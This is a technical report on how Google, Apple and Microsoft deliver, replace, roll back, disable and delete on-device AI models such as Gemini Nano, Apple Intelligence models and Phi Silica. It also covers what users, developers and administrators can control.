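Gemini Nano's features depend on some of the smaller models, which gives Google another way to stop those features. Chromium's code lists text safety and language detection as supplementary models for the on-device system. According to a comment in the code, the process that runs the large model needs language detection too.

A missing safety classifier stops only the Gemini Nano features whose configuration requires one. Google could therefore stop those features by leaving text safety out of its reply. Google does not publish a list of these features, so an outsider would have to read the configuration files on a real computer to predict which ones would stop.

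Google could switch off a single feature by withdrawing its configuration. In *What does Gemini think about your brand?*, the search-marketing firm Dejan reports finding the configuration for scam detection in Chrome's optimization guide model store. The file contains the prompt Gemini Nano uses to judge a page. If the prediction manager treats this file like its other models, it would delete the file when the service's reply has no entry for it. Scam detection should then stop while other features keep working.

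Removing a small supporting file should stop a feature within about a day on a browser in regular use, without a restart. A flag can arrive within half an hour but takes effect only after the user closes and reopens Chrome, so removing the file could be faster on a browser that stays open for weeks. The model's weights remain on the disk after the file is removed.

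## Replacing, disabling and deleting Gemini Nano on Android

An Android phone keeps Gemini Nano in AICore, a system service, and all the apps that use the model share one copy. Google can replace that copy without updating Android. The old version stays on the phone for up to three days so the phone can go back to it if the new one fails. Google documents no command for deleting a particular version, either from its servers or on the phone. The evidence is thinner than for Chrome because AICore's source code isn't public. It consists mostly of Google's documentation and what outsiders have recorded about the apps on real phones.

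### Four layers with separate updates

| Layer | What it contains | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Android system image | The operating system, with the list of packages that may connect to AICore | A full system update |
| AICore app | The software that manages and runs the model | An app update through Google system services |
| Private Compute Services app | The connection to Google's servers | An app update through Google Play |
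| Model files | The weights and adapters | A background download |

The AICore app is tiny compared with the model. Bayton's *AICore*, an entry in a catalogue of Android system apps on real devices, lists the app at 1.4 to 5.4 MB, while the models that Google ships total roughly 3 to 4 GB, according to the conference talk *Gemini Nano on device* (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026). Google planned early on to update the app separately. When AICore was new, PiunikaWeb (2023) reported that Android 14 contained a placeholder for it, which is how Google prepares system apps that it means to update through the Play Store.

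According to Google's developer page *Gemini Nano*, AICore is isolated from most other packages, with exceptions for certain system packages, and the list of exceptions can change only in a full Android update. Full updates are the slowest kind, but requiring one protects users' data, because nobody can open AICore to another package through a quiet app update. However, if a permitted package misused the model, removing it from the list would also take a full update, which older phones may never get.

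### Downloading a model without internet access

AICore handles messages, recordings and other private material, so Google runs it under the rules of Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android for features that process sensitive data. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) gives the example of a keyboard that suggests replies. The code that reads the conversation and gets suggestions from Gemini Nano runs inside the isolated area, so the keyboard app never needs access to the conversation. AICore can exchange data only with a few packages that follow the same rules, and it can't connect to the internet directly.

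Private Compute Services, a separate app whose code Google publishes, makes the network connection for AICore. Bayton's records from real phones match this description. The longest permission list for AICore has 19 entries and doesn't include INTERNET, which an Android app needs to open a network connection. Bayton's *Private Compute Services* lists INTERNET and a permission to connect to the AICore service.

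Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021), a short description that accompanies the public code, lists four functions in a copy from April 2025. Two of them could deliver a model. HTTP download fetches "static resources like updated ML models" over the ordinary web protocol. Protected Download also checks the file against a binary transparency log, a public record of the files that Google has officially released. Google doesn't specify which of the two delivers Gemini Nano.

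The difference matters more for security than for withdrawing models. With a transparency log, a phone could reject a file that had a valid signature but that Google had never released. A withdrawn model would presumably still pass, because Google had once released it.

The other two functions are private information retrieval, which hides from the server which part of a dataset a phone has downloaded, and federated computing, which gathers statistics from many phones without collecting their raw data. None of the four functions is a command to delete a file. Private Compute Services could still deliver a configuration file that triggers a deletion by AICore's own code, but Google documents no such file.

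An administrator can block model downloads by accident by disabling Private Compute Services. Bayton advises companies to treat the service as optional and to test before disabling it on many devices, since disabling it stops the updates it fetches for Android's intelligence features. On a phone with Gemini Nano, this should also block a corrected model. Disabling the service could also stop a deleted model from being downloaded again.

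Some developer blogs say instead that Google Play Services downloads the weights, or only the parts of them that have changed. The software studio NineTwoThree attributes the downloads to Google Play system updates. Neither account matches Google's documentation, in which model downloads go through Private Compute Services. The partial downloads probably come from another product, Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, which lets developers ship models for their own apps and sends only the differences between the old and new files. Google tells developers not to offer those models to other apps, whereas Gemini Nano is a shared model. No Google document describes partial downloads for Gemini Nano, so anyone planning a replacement should allow for the full size.

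### Replacing the model

AICore manages updates to Gemini Nano, so neither the phone's owner nor an app's developer has to do anything. Google doesn't publish how often AICore checks for a new version. Preview models download over Wi-Fi, and production models may well do the same. If so, a phone that only uses mobile data could keep a faulty version indefinitely.

A change to a table in Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* is the best public evidence that Google replaces Gemini Nano on phones already in use. In July 2026, the table listed the four Pixel 9 phones under nano-v2, the model's second generation. By November, Google had moved them to nano-v3, the generation on the Pixel 10. Google may only have corrected an error in the table, but more likely it replaced the base model on these phones, which had been on sale since 2024.

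The other 27 devices on the nano-v2 list, from makers such as Honor, Samsung and Xiaomi, were still on it in November. The Pixel 10 hadn't moved to nano-v4 either. The table lists that version only for the Pixel 11 family and three Samsung foldables. If Google found a serious fault in nano-v2, it couldn't count on moving every phone to a newer generation. It might also have to prepare a corrected nano-v2 and test it on each type of hardware, because AICore optimises the model for the phone's chip.

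Users may notice when Gemini Nano is being replaced. A photograph in Android Central's *Google finally explains why the AICore app is eating up your storage* shows the Weather app on a Pixel 10 displaying "Gemini Nano updating", so at least one app can temporarily lose its AI feature during a replacement.

### Three days with two versions

Google's help page *About Android AICore* explains why AICore sometimes takes up more storage than expected. When AICore updates a model, the phone keeps both the old and the new version for up to three days. If the new version "encounters an error", the phone can go back to the old one instantly, without downloading gigabytes again. The system frees the extra space once it has confirmed that the update is stable.

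This arrangement helps if the new version is faulty, but it gets in the way if Google is trying to withdraw the old one.

| Time since the update | If the new version is faulty | If Google wants to withdraw the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three days | The phone can return to the old version at once | The old weights may still be on the phone, and an error can bring them back into use |
| After the clean-up | Returning to the old version takes a full download | The old weights are gone |

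Suppose a court orders Google to stop using version A, and Google replaces it with version B. A phone that installs B on Monday may keep A's weights until Thursday. If B crashes on Tuesday, the phone may automatically switch back to A, which would breach the order. Google documents no way to mark A as a version that phones must not return to.

Google doesn't define what counts as an error. A phone can detect that a model has failed to load, but a model that gives dangerous medical advice runs normally, so the automatic rollback probably wouldn't react to it. Google also doesn't say whether it can start a rollback from its servers. If it can't, it would have to correct bad advice by sending out another version, even if the phone still had a good one.

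The two copies also take up space. According to Android Central, some users have found AICore using as much as 11 GB. Two sets of models at 3 to 4 GB each total 6 to 8 GB, so the three-day rule accounts for most of that figure but perhaps not all of it. A nearly full phone may be unable to install a replacement, and Google's *GenAiException.ErrorCode* lists an insufficient-storage error that apps can receive. Chrome deletes its copy of Gemini Nano when the disk fills up, but Google describes no such rule for AICore.

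### Choosing a Gemini Nano 4 variant

Developers can also install a model before its general release. On 2 April 2026, 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reported that Google had opened early access to two variants of Gemini Nano 4. The Full variant gives the best answers, and the Fast variant uses a smaller model that runs about three times as fast. Both derive from Google's openly published Gemma 4 models. Android Authority lists the two underlying Gemma models at 4.2 GB and 5.9 GB, so a tester who downloads both variants may add about 10 GB to what AICore already stores.

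The preview runs on AI chips from Google, MediaTek and Qualcomm. According to the Android Developers Blog (2026), other supported devices initially ran it on their main processor, with performance that doesn't represent the finished product.

Google has changed how testers join and leave, and the change affects the model files. Under the older procedure, described in Google's *AICore Developer Preview program*, a tester joined a Google group and a testing programme, then installed a beta version of AICore. Joining enrolled every supported device on the tester's account. To leave, the tester quit the programme, removed AICore's updates and installed the production version. The phone then had to download its models again before any AICore feature would work.

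In the newer procedure, described in Google's *AICore Developer Preview*, the tester only has to turn on a switch in Android's developer options, open the AICore app and pick the Fast or Full model, which the phone downloads in the background. Turning the switch off removes the app's icon and stops apps from using preview models, but production features keep working without a new download.

This is more convenient, but Google describes it only as a way to disable the preview models. The instructions don't mention deleting the models' files, so several gigabytes of weights may stay on the phone after the tester opts out. The AICore app has a "Manage AI models" page that shows which models are available, but Google doesn't mention a delete button there.

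### Who can disable the model

Google's most powerful tool is an update to the AICore app, which manages the model files. A new version could disable or delete a file, or block it from loading. Google appears to build the app often. Jetstream, a Japanese site that takes Android apps apart, analysed versions dated 5 February and 5 March 2026. Two dates are too few to establish a schedule, but they suggest that Google wouldn't have to wait for a new Android release to update the app.

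A server-side switch would be quicker, and AICore seems able to support one. Its permissions in Bayton's catalogue include READ_DEVICE_CONFIG and READ_GSERVICES, which let an app read settings that Google can change remotely. These permissions show only what AICore may do, and Google doesn't publish which settings it reads. Google's diagram of the service also includes a feature configuration between the app's request and the model, so Google may be able to switch off one feature, such as summarising, without affecting another, such as proofreading.

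Zhang and Couque explain that Google adapts Gemini Nano to particular apps with LoRA adapters, trains safety data into those adapters, and runs separate filters on input and output text. Google may therefore be able to fix a fault in one feature by correcting an adapter or tightening a filter, without replacing the base model. It doesn't document whether it can deliver these parts separately from the base model on Android, as it does with adapters in Chrome.

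Phone makers also have some influence, since the available features vary by device and manufacturer, according to Google's help page. A maker can change the list of permitted packages in a system update, but no public document describes a phone maker disabling or deleting Gemini Nano.

Developers can find it hard to tell when Google has withdrawn support for a phone. In *Google AI Edge SDK supported android devices*, a thread on Google's AI forum, a developer describes choosing a Samsung Galaxy S24 because Google's documentation listed it as supported. The test app failed with the message "Required LLM feature not found", and when the developer checked the documentation again, Google had changed it. The developer couldn't tell whether Google had withdrawn support or the phone had never worked.

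Bayton recorded the AICore app on a Galaxy S24 in May, but Google's device table still didn't list the phone in November 2026. The app's presence therefore doesn't show that other apps can use Gemini Nano on that phone, or even that the model is there. Bayton also found AICore on a Pixel 6, which isn't in the table either.

The phone's owner has a switch in the developer options called "Enable on-device GenAI Features". A reply in *Gemini Nano*, another thread on the same forum, advises a developer whose download failed to make sure it is on. Turning it off should presumably stop apps from using the model, but the reply doesn't mention what happens to files already on the phone.

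A company that manages its employees' phones can act on the whole AICore app. Bayton provides commands for this that run through Android Debug Bridge, a tool for controlling a phone from a computer, and suggests building equivalents into the company's management software. Each command can be reversed with another. Bayton recommends trying them on a test device first, because the catalogue doesn't yet show which packages are safe to change. Disabling AICore would stop every feature that depends on it, including scam detection.

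### Deleting the files

The closest thing to a deletion procedure in Google's documentation is the old way of leaving the preview. The user opens the AICore page under Google's system services and taps "Remove updates", which uninstalls the updated app. Google warns that the phone must then download its models again, so the old copies are either gone or no longer usable. This affects all of AICore's models, and the user can't delete only a faulty version.

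Clearing AICore's data in Android's settings probably has the same effect. The Japanese edition of Google's *GenAI Summarization API* groups this with uninstalling and reinstalling the app, as resets after which AICore may not have finished setting itself up, but it doesn't say that clearing the data deletes the weights. An administrator can also uninstall AICore for one user of the phone with a debugging command. Bayton notes that the app can still be restored from a copy in the system image, and that one option of the command keeps the app's data. Anyone trying to delete the model would want to omit that option.

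None of these methods blocks a new download. Once the production version of AICore is restored, the phone can download its models again, and an app can request them. Keeping the models off the phone requires a second step, such as leaving AICore disabled, because Google documents no Android equivalent of Chrome's On-device AI setting.

Google's help page, its developer pages and the description of Private Compute Services don't mention a command for deleting models remotely. AICore can delete model files, because it removes old versions after an update. Google could therefore delete a version from phones by releasing a replacement and letting AICore remove the old one, or it could add a deletion command in an update to the app. Google may already have an unpublished command, but outsiders can't assume it does when judging whether Google could withdraw a model.

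### What an app sees when the model is missing

Apps reach Gemini Nano through ML Kit, Google's library of ready-made AI functions. Before using the model, an app calls a function such as checkStatus(), which returns one of four statuses. Google's *FeatureStatus* defines these statuses. The last column of the table lists their likely causes.

| Status | Meaning | What may have happened to the model |
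|---|---|---|
| AVAILABLE | The feature is ready to use | The phone has a working version, perhaps a replacement |
| DOWNLOADING | A download is in progress | The model is arriving for the first time or after a deletion |
| DOWNLOADABLE | The feature can arrive on request | The phone never had the model, or somebody deleted it |
| UNAVAILABLE | The phone can't offer the feature | The phone doesn't support it, or somebody has switched it off |

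None of the four states means "withdrawn". An app that receives UNAVAILABLE can't distinguish between a dangerous model that Google has withdrawn and a phone that was never powerful enough to run the model. The error codes are a little more specific. One means that AICore is missing or too old, and an app would probably receive it after an administrator had removed the service. Another means that the Android version is too low. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, reports the same four states in *OnDeviceModelStatus*.

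According to Google's *Select a model*, an app can call download() when the model's status is DOWNLOADABLE. A user who has deleted the model to save space may therefore get it back by opening an app that uses it to summarise something. If Google had stopped offering the model, the status would presumably change to UNAVAILABLE, but Google doesn't describe that case.

An app can choose between stable and preview models and between Full and Fast, but it can't request a particular build. The stable setting always selects the latest fully tested version for consumer devices. This makes it easier to withdraw a version, because no app can keep using it once AICore has switched to the new one. But a developer who distrusts the new version can't return to the previous one, even during the three days when both are on the phone.

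Android apps can call getBaseModelName() to check which version of Gemini Nano is on the phone, an option Chrome doesn't give to web pages. A developer could use it to make an app refuse nano-v2 but continue to work with nano-v3. This requires no action by Google, but it protects only that app's users. Google's table groups phones by generation, and if the function reports only the generation, the app can't distinguish a faulty build of nano-v2 from a corrected one.

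Some apps keep working after Gemini Nano is removed. With Firebase's hybrid option, an app automatically sends requests to a larger Gemini model in Google's data centres when Gemini Nano is unavailable. The user may not notice, but text that used to stay on the phone now leaves it. A company that removes Gemini Nano from its phones for privacy reasons should first check which of its apps use this fallback.

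## Replacing, disabling and deleting Apple Intelligence models

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features in iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple's other devices. Apple ties its main language model to the operating system, so users normally get a new version by installing a system update, whereas Google can replace Gemini Nano without updating Android. Apple also controls from its servers whether the model files reach a device, as some iPhone 17 buyers found in September 2025. Apple documents no command for deleting a model remotely. In iOS 27, the current iPhone system, Apple has removed the single switch that turned off all the features.

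### The update and the download that follows

A system update installs the software that runs the models, and the device then downloads the model files separately. According to iDrop News' *Apple Resolves Issues with AI Models in iPhone 17 Lineup*, Apple leaves the files off new iPhones to avoid wasting space for people who won't use them. In iOS 26, the phone downloaded them when its owner turned on Apple Intelligence, which could take from several minutes to more than an hour. Apple recommends Wi-Fi but doesn't require it, though iDrop News had seen numerous reports of the download failing over mobile connections. A phone that never joins a Wi-Fi network might therefore not receive a corrected model either.

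Since iOS 27 came out in September 2026, owners no longer have to opt in to Apple Intelligence. Apple's support page *Get started with the next generation of Apple Intelligence* describes the features as automatically available once an eligible device has the update. They use up to 14 GB on the most powerful devices, 8 GB on most others and 1.5 GB on an Apple Watch. The extra 6 GB on the most powerful devices holds a larger model for adjustable Siri voices and more accurate dictation, according to 24tv.ua's *Apple Intelligence почав займати майже вдвічі більше пам'яті на нових iPhone*.

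### How MobileAsset stores and loads the models

Apple delivers the models through MobileAsset, its system for distributing files that the operating system uses but doesn't contain, such as Siri's voices and lists of trusted security certificates. A background program, mobileassetd, downloads the files. In *mobileassetd network activity*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that the program just handles the requests it gets, and that no central system makes sure everything has arrived. A Mac can therefore run the newest macOS while some of its models are still missing.

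Each Mac also has a catalogue of the models that its features need. boberito (2025), in *IQ Check*, a post on the forum of the device-management company Jamf, found a copy in the diagnostic archive that macOS can produce. The catalogue lists the models for each feature and language, with a status for each one. Some statuses describe ordinary problems, such as a stalled download or a full disk. Others are more relevant to a withdrawal:

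| Status in the catalogue | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Not subscribed | The device requests only the models it has subscribed to |
| Server returned no asset | Apple's servers can answer a request without supplying a model |
| Mismatch between the version in use and the latest available | A device can keep using an old version after a newer one comes out |

Chrome deletes one of its smaller models if Google's service leaves it out of a reply. Apple's catalogue has a status for a similar situation, but the list doesn't show whether the device then deletes its copy.

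The models are mostly stored in cryptexes, sealed disk images that the system attaches to its file system. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) reconstructs the process from a Mac's startup log. For each image, macOS validates the signed file, begins attaching the image under /System/Library/AssetsV2, checks a fingerprint of the image's whole file system, and then finishes attaching it. The Mac processed 23 images, totaling 7.2 GB, in 0.78 seconds. One contained security certificates and the rest were for AI. iPhones and iPads also load cryptexes, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *PKI trust store*.

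Because macOS repeats these checks at startup, a model altered on disk should fail to load after the next restart. A withdrawn model would presumably still pass, unless Apple also changed what the checks accept.

The file names show one large image for the base language model, another for the image generator, and many smaller ones whose names include MAIL_REPLY, PROOFREADING_REVIEW or SUMMARIZATION. Apple may therefore be able to replace the files for one feature without changing the base model. Withholding one of these small images might not stop the feature, though. Most of their names also contain DRAFT, which probably refers to a draft model, a small model that speeds up the large one by proposing words for it to check. Without its draft model, a feature might only run more slowly.

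In *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum, a MacBook Air owner listed the largest files. The disk image for the image generator took up 1.9 GB, and the one for the language model took up 1.5 GB. Two files named model.hwx added 1.4 and 1.3 GB. The model.hwx files may be versions of the same models compiled for the Mac's chip. If so, deleting only the disk images would leave the weights on the Mac in another form.

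### Which system version brings which model

| System version | Language model on the device |
|---|---|
| 26.0 to 26.3 | The first model for version 26 |
| 26.4 and later versions of 26 | An updated model that follows instructions and uses software tools better |
| 27 | AFM 3 Core, or AFM 3 Core Advanced on the most powerful devices |

Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a change log for developers, states in its entries for 26.4 and 27 that the model changes when a person updates the system. In June 2026, a developer asked how often Apple updates the weights. An Apple engineer, replying in Apple's *For Model Control & Metadata*, confirmed that the model changes as part of system updates but gave no interval.

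If the 26.4 model gave dangerous advice, Apple would therefore normally have to correct it with another system release. People who put off the update would keep the faulty model. Version 27 has two models, so a fault in both would need two corrections. The larger model runs on devices such as the iPhone 17 Pro and on recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory, according to a developer forum reply that quotes Apple.

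In Apple's *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, another engineer told developers that apps can't choose or keep a particular model version, or look up which one they are using. But according to Apple's *Use different model in foundation model*, the device type and system version determine the model, so an app can use them to work out which model it has. A developer who distrusts the first version 26 model could stop an app from using it on 26.0 to 26.3. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* gives code for the same version check, so that apps can send different instructions to the old and new models. Apple also suggests keeping those instructions on a server, where a developer can correct them without releasing an app update.

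Apple tells developers to record the old model's output before a change, because the older model is available only as part of the beta programme. Apple doesn't describe a way to return an updated phone to the previous model, whereas an Android phone keeps the old version of Gemini Nano for up to three days. According to Apple's support page, storage use can exceed the stated limits during an update and shortly afterwards, "as new models are downloaded and older ones are removed". Apple doesn't define "shortly" or explain whether the old model keeps working until the new one is ready.

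Apple retires parts of its models this way. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) compares the images in macOS 26.2 with those in 15.5. Ten are new and five are gone, including one for judging the urgency of messages and one named as a safety guardrail for language. The comparison shows that macOS no longer loads those five, but not that their files have been deleted from the disk.

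### Did the base weights change in 26.4?

Apple's adapter rules make it less certain what changed in 26.4. Developers must retrain their adapters for each new base model (Apple, 2025). An app without a compatible adapter gets an error, according to Apple documentation that the developer Crosley quotes.

A new base model in 26.4 should therefore have required a new training toolkit. Apple released a second toolkit when the base model changed during testing of version 26. But Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* lists a single final toolkit, 26.0.0, for the whole of version 26.

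Apple may have kept the same base weights in 26.4 and improved the model another way, such as with an adapter of its own. It already uses adapters to recover the quality lost when it compresses the base model's weights to 2 bits each. Alternatively, 26.4 may contain both the old and new weights, or the list of toolkits may be incomplete. If a court had ordered Apple to stop distributing certain weights, a change log announcing a new model wouldn't be enough to show that Apple had removed the old ones.

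A developer's adapter takes up about 160 MB, and a copy left behind after the update to version 27 has no supported use.

### Model updates between system versions

MobileAsset can probably replace a model without a system update, although Apple doesn't document this. The best evidence is a reader's comment on Natasha's programming blog. The reader wrote that Apple engineers had said to expect new models with each new system version, but that during the first beta of version 26, users received a model update in the Apple Intelligence settings without a new system version. This is a single recollection about test software, but it is consistent with Apple storing the models as separate files with their own download service.

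The Eclectic Light Company concludes that Apple installs and updates the images as part of macOS updates, though it accepts that Apple could also install and update them separately. It bases this partly on the startup log, which gives the same compilation time, 19:49:43 on 22 April 2025, for all 23 images and for the three that hold parts of macOS itself. Apple is unlikely to have finished 26 disk images in the same second. The log more likely records when the file-system software that wrote the entries was compiled, so the time doesn't show when the models reached the Mac.

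Apple has used MobileAsset to update other kinds of file more often. Apple's *OTATrustUtilities.m*, older source code for handling security certificates, sets a default update period of 12 hours for one set of certificate data. The same file also defines a kill switch for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for checking websites' certificates. Apple could build something similar for models, but no public document or code shows that it has.

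### The iPhone 17 download failure

Soon after Apple began selling the iPhone 17 family and the iPhone Air in September 2025, some buyers found that they couldn't use Apple Intelligence. An early report, heise's *Apple Intelligence Bug*, describes an owner in the European Union whose features worked for two days and then stopped, and whose phone asked to download the files again. The settings showed 6.59 GB as installed, but the phone never activated the features. Restarting the phone, turning the setting off and on, resetting the network settings and signing out of the Apple account didn't help. iDrop News reported that other buyers had never been able to use the features.

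Apple's support staff reportedly told customers that the company was working on an update, and heise's report suggested that server changes alone would not be enough. Apple then released iOS 26.0.1, which didn't fix the problem. Many owners expected to wait until the end of October for iOS 26.1.

On 7 October, MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Issue on iPhone 17 and iPhone Air Models Now Fixed* (2025) reported that one of the site's contributors and other affected owners could now download the models. The fix didn't require a system update. 9to5Mac's *Apple fixes Apple Intelligence bug affecting iPhone 17 and iPhone Air* said that the files should arrive in the background and that the fix came almost three weeks after the phones' release. Some owners still had to restart the phone or turn Apple Intelligence off and on, according to heise's *Apple fixes Apple Intelligence problem with iPhone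 17*.

Apple never publicly explained the cause. heise wondered whether Apple had run into trouble adapting the models to the new A19 chip. iDrop News thought Apple had probably adjusted the availability or authentication settings for the downloads. The downloads started working without a system software update, so Apple almost certainly made the change on its servers.

The case is good evidence that Apple's servers can control whether a phone receives a model. Apple could withhold a faulty version from new phones and from any phone that hadn't finished downloading it. But the case doesn't show that Apple can remove a model already installed.

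The closest example of that is the case of the owner whose features stopped after two days, because Apple Intelligence had been working on the phone before something disabled it. The phone may have been replacing its model and failed partway through. If so, a failed replacement can leave an iPhone without a working model, even though the phone still stores gigabytes of model files.

### What turning Apple Intelligence off does to the files

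| Action | Effect on the features | Effect on the model files |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off the main switch, before iOS 27 | All off | In one test, they stayed until the phone ran out of space |
| Turning off separate features in iOS 27 | The chosen ones are off | They stay, though iOS may delete unused files when space is very low |
| Giving Siri an unsupported language in iOS 27 | Apple Intelligence is unavailable | Users report that nearly all of them go after a restart |
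| Restricting features through device management | The chosen ones are off | Apple documents no deletion |

Sources disagree about whether turning off Apple Intelligence deletes its models. UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026), a university help page from shortly before iOS 27, says that turning it off removes them automatically. BusinessGhana's *Take Back Your iPhone Storage*, an article about an earlier version of iOS, describes a test in which the iPhone still listed the files after the switch was off. When the tester then filled up the phone's storage, the Apple Intelligence data shrank from 5.89 GB to 2.87 GB. Apple may have changed this behaviour later, but a measurement on one phone is still better evidence than an untested instruction.

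The switch also didn't always stay off. After people installed iOS 18.3.2 in March 2025, they saw a welcome screen whose only button, "Continue", turned Apple Intelligence back on. MacRumors' *PSA* (2025) told readers who didn't want the features to turn them off again in Settings. An organisation that relied on this switch would have had to check it after every update.

iOS 27 has no such switch. Engadget's *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features* lists the separate settings that have replaced it. Those for summaries and suggested replies are spread across several apps' pages in Settings. Writing Tools and image creation have theirs under Screen Time, Apple's system for parental controls. Turning everything off still doesn't free the space, according to Engadget's *How much storage does Apple Intelligence use on your iPhone?*, because iOS keeps the files in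 case the owner has a change of mind. People have reported that iOS deletes unused files when storage runs critically low.

### Changing the language or region

The most effective way to delete the models from an iphone with iOS 27 is to give Siri a different language setting from the phone's, a workaround that users discovered. Apple Intelligence requires both to be set to the same supported language. If the phone is in US English, a user can switch only Siri to Canadian English and restart. The files then shrink from several gigabytes to about 100 MB, according to the Romanian article *iOS 27 poate ocupa până la 15 GB în plus pe iPhone*. Irish, South African and New Zealand English reportedly work too, and Siri continues to understand English.

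Apple says on its support page that changing Siri's language might make Apple Intelligence unavailable, but doesn't mention deleting the models. Engadget warns that a future update could break the workaround. The models would presumably also come back if Apple added support for Canadian English, or if the owner changed Siri's language back. Changing the language is therefore a reasonable way to free up space on one phone, but a company can't rely on it to keep the models off hundreds of phones.

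Changing region is less useful. Apple Intelligence keeps working when the device's owner travels. On a device bought outside mainland China, it stops only if the device is in mainland China and the owner's Apple account is also set to that region. Even where the features are unavailable, the files can take up space, according to the Romanian article. Fakti.bg's *Heres how to free up to 15GB of space on your iPhone* gives iPhones in the European Union as an example, but this is a poor example because Apple lists many of the iOS 27 features as available there. Changing the account's region can also require cancelling subscriptions and using up the account's balance first.

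### What administrators can restrict

An organisation that manages its employees' Apple devices can turn off individual features. boberito lists settings for Writing Tools, suggested replies in Mail, page summaries in Safari and summaries of recordings in Notes. Other settings block outside services such as ChatGPT. Apple added no new settings for Apple Intelligence in macOS 26.0.

In June 2026 an administrator asked on Apple's developer forum for a way to allow only the AI features that run on the device. An Apple product manager replied that there was none, but that administrators could turn off individual features that might use Apple's data centres. Apple planned to add more controls for the new Siri in later test versions of its systems.

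These settings stop features from running, but Apple doesn't say that any of them delete the models or block their download. An administrator could therefore turn off every listed feature and still have 8 GB of model files on each phone. Chrome's enterprise policy, by contrast, removes Gemini Nano and keeps it off the computer.

### Models that apps bring themselves

Apps can also include their own models, which Apple neither trains nor replaces. In version 27, apps can run these models through Core AI, a new Apple framework. According to Crosley's *Core AI*, the app supplies a source file containing the model in a general form, and Core AI converts it into a copy specialised for the device's chip. This conversion is slow for large models, so Core AI caches the copy and reuses it each time the app runs the model.

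Any change to the operating system makes the specialised copy unusable, even a security patch or a small update such as 27.1 to 27.2, according to an Apple engineer's June 2026 reply to a developer in Apple's *Specialized models across OS updates*. The device then needs the source file to make a new copy, because the old one doesn't contain enough information.

If the app has kept the source file, the user may notice only a slow start after the update. But Apple's documentation allows developers to delete the source file to save space, and an app that has done so must download the whole model again. If the phone is offline, that app's AI feature won't work until the phone reconnects.

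A system update can therefore disable an app's model only until the app rebuilds or downloads the same version. Apple's engineer was describing only the models that apps supply, not Apple's own language model, which Apple replaces through system updates and MobileAsset.

Developers have to withdraw models from their apps themselves. The engineer explained that users can't delete a permanently stored specialised copy in the phone's settings, and that it has to be deleted through the app. A developer could build the app in advance to check a server for withdrawn versions and delete both the source file and the specialised copy.

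Without such a check, a developer could still remove the model from the download server. Phones that had deleted the source file would then lose the model at their next system update because they could not rebuild it, while phones that still had the file would keep using the withdrawn model.

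## Replacing, disabling and deleting AI components in Windows

Microsoft replaces the AI models on Windows PCs about once a month through Windows Update. Since summer 2026, users have been able to delete one of these models, the image generator. Most other controls stop features from running but appear to leave the models on the disk. Microsoft doesn't document a command for deleting a model remotely, though Windows Update could probably deliver such a command.

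### How the models reach a PC

The models run on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers whose neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for AI calculations, can perform at least 40 trillion operations a second. Microsoft's consumer page describes four AI components, but Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* counts nine in Microsoft's release list.

| Component | What it does | How updates arrive |
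|---|---|---|
| Phi Silica | Summarises, rewrites and generates text | Separate packages for Intel, AMD and Qualcomm chips |
| Image Creation | Generates pictures | Separate packages for Intel, AMD and Qualcomm chips |
| Image Processing | Scales pictures and separates foreground from background | Separate packages for Intel, AMD and Qualcomm chips |
| Image Transform | Removes objects from pictures and fills the gap | One package for all chips |
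| Execution Provider | Runs models on a particular maker's hardware | Separate packages for each maker's software |
| Image Search, Content Extraction, Semantic Analysis, Settings Model | Search and analysis, judging by their names | Inside the cumulative update |

A cumulative update is the regular Windows update that also contains all earlier fixes. Each Windows update is identified by a KB number. In Microsoft's release history, Phi Silica has its own KB numbers, but Image Search, Semantic Analysis and Content Extraction share the cumulative update's number, so Microsoft would normally have to release a fix for a faulty search model with that month's other changes to Windows.

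Administrators can also download cumulative updates as files. These files include AI models, which is why they have grown from under 800 MB to between 4 and 5 GB, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates*. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 KB5101684 update* (2026) lists the optional July 2026 update at almost 5.3 GB for Intel and AMD PCs and 4.9 GB for Arm PCs. Windows installs the models only on Copilot+ PCs, even if the update file on another PC contains them.

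Microsoft prepares most of the models separately for each chipmaker. For example, Intel PCs get a build of Image Creation optimised for OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, according to Microsoft's *KB5124885* (2026). On 30 April 2026, Microsoft needed seven packages to update Phi Silica on all PCs. Three were for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2, and four were for version 26H1, which has an extra Qualcomm variant called Phi Silica J32. To withdraw Phi Silica completely, Microsoft would have to withdraw every package in use at the time.

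### The chain of Phi Silica updates

In August 2026, Microsoft released version 1.2608.951.0 of Phi Silica for Intel PCs. According to Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026), this update replaces KB5121638, and Windows Update downloads and installs it automatically. The PC must already have the latest cumulative update for version 24H2 or 25H2.

Earlier help articles follow the same pattern, so it's possible to trace parts of the chain back to 2025:

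| Release | Package for Intel PCs | Version of Phi Silica | Package it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | KB5072642 | 1.2511.1196.0 | KB5067466 |
| 24 February 2026 | KB5079255 | 1.2602.1451.0 | KB5075032 |
| August 2026 | KB5124880 | 1.2608.951.0 | KB5121638 |

KB5124880 doesn't require the previous Phi Silica package, so a PC that has missed several releases should be able to install the newest one directly, as long as Windows is up to date. An administrator who delays cumulative updates therefore delays corrected models too.

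This requirement may affect older PCs permanently. Microsoft stopped updating the Home and Pro editions of version 24H2 on 13 October 2026, and it hasn't said whether PCs running them still receive new AI components. If they don't, owners would have to upgrade to a newer version of Windows to get a fix for a faulty model.

"Replaces" in these articles refers to the update packages. Microsoft doesn't explain when Windows deletes the old weights, or whether it keeps them for a few days in case the new ones fail, as Android does. The PC's update history lists the installed version, but this alone doesn't show that the previous files were deleted.

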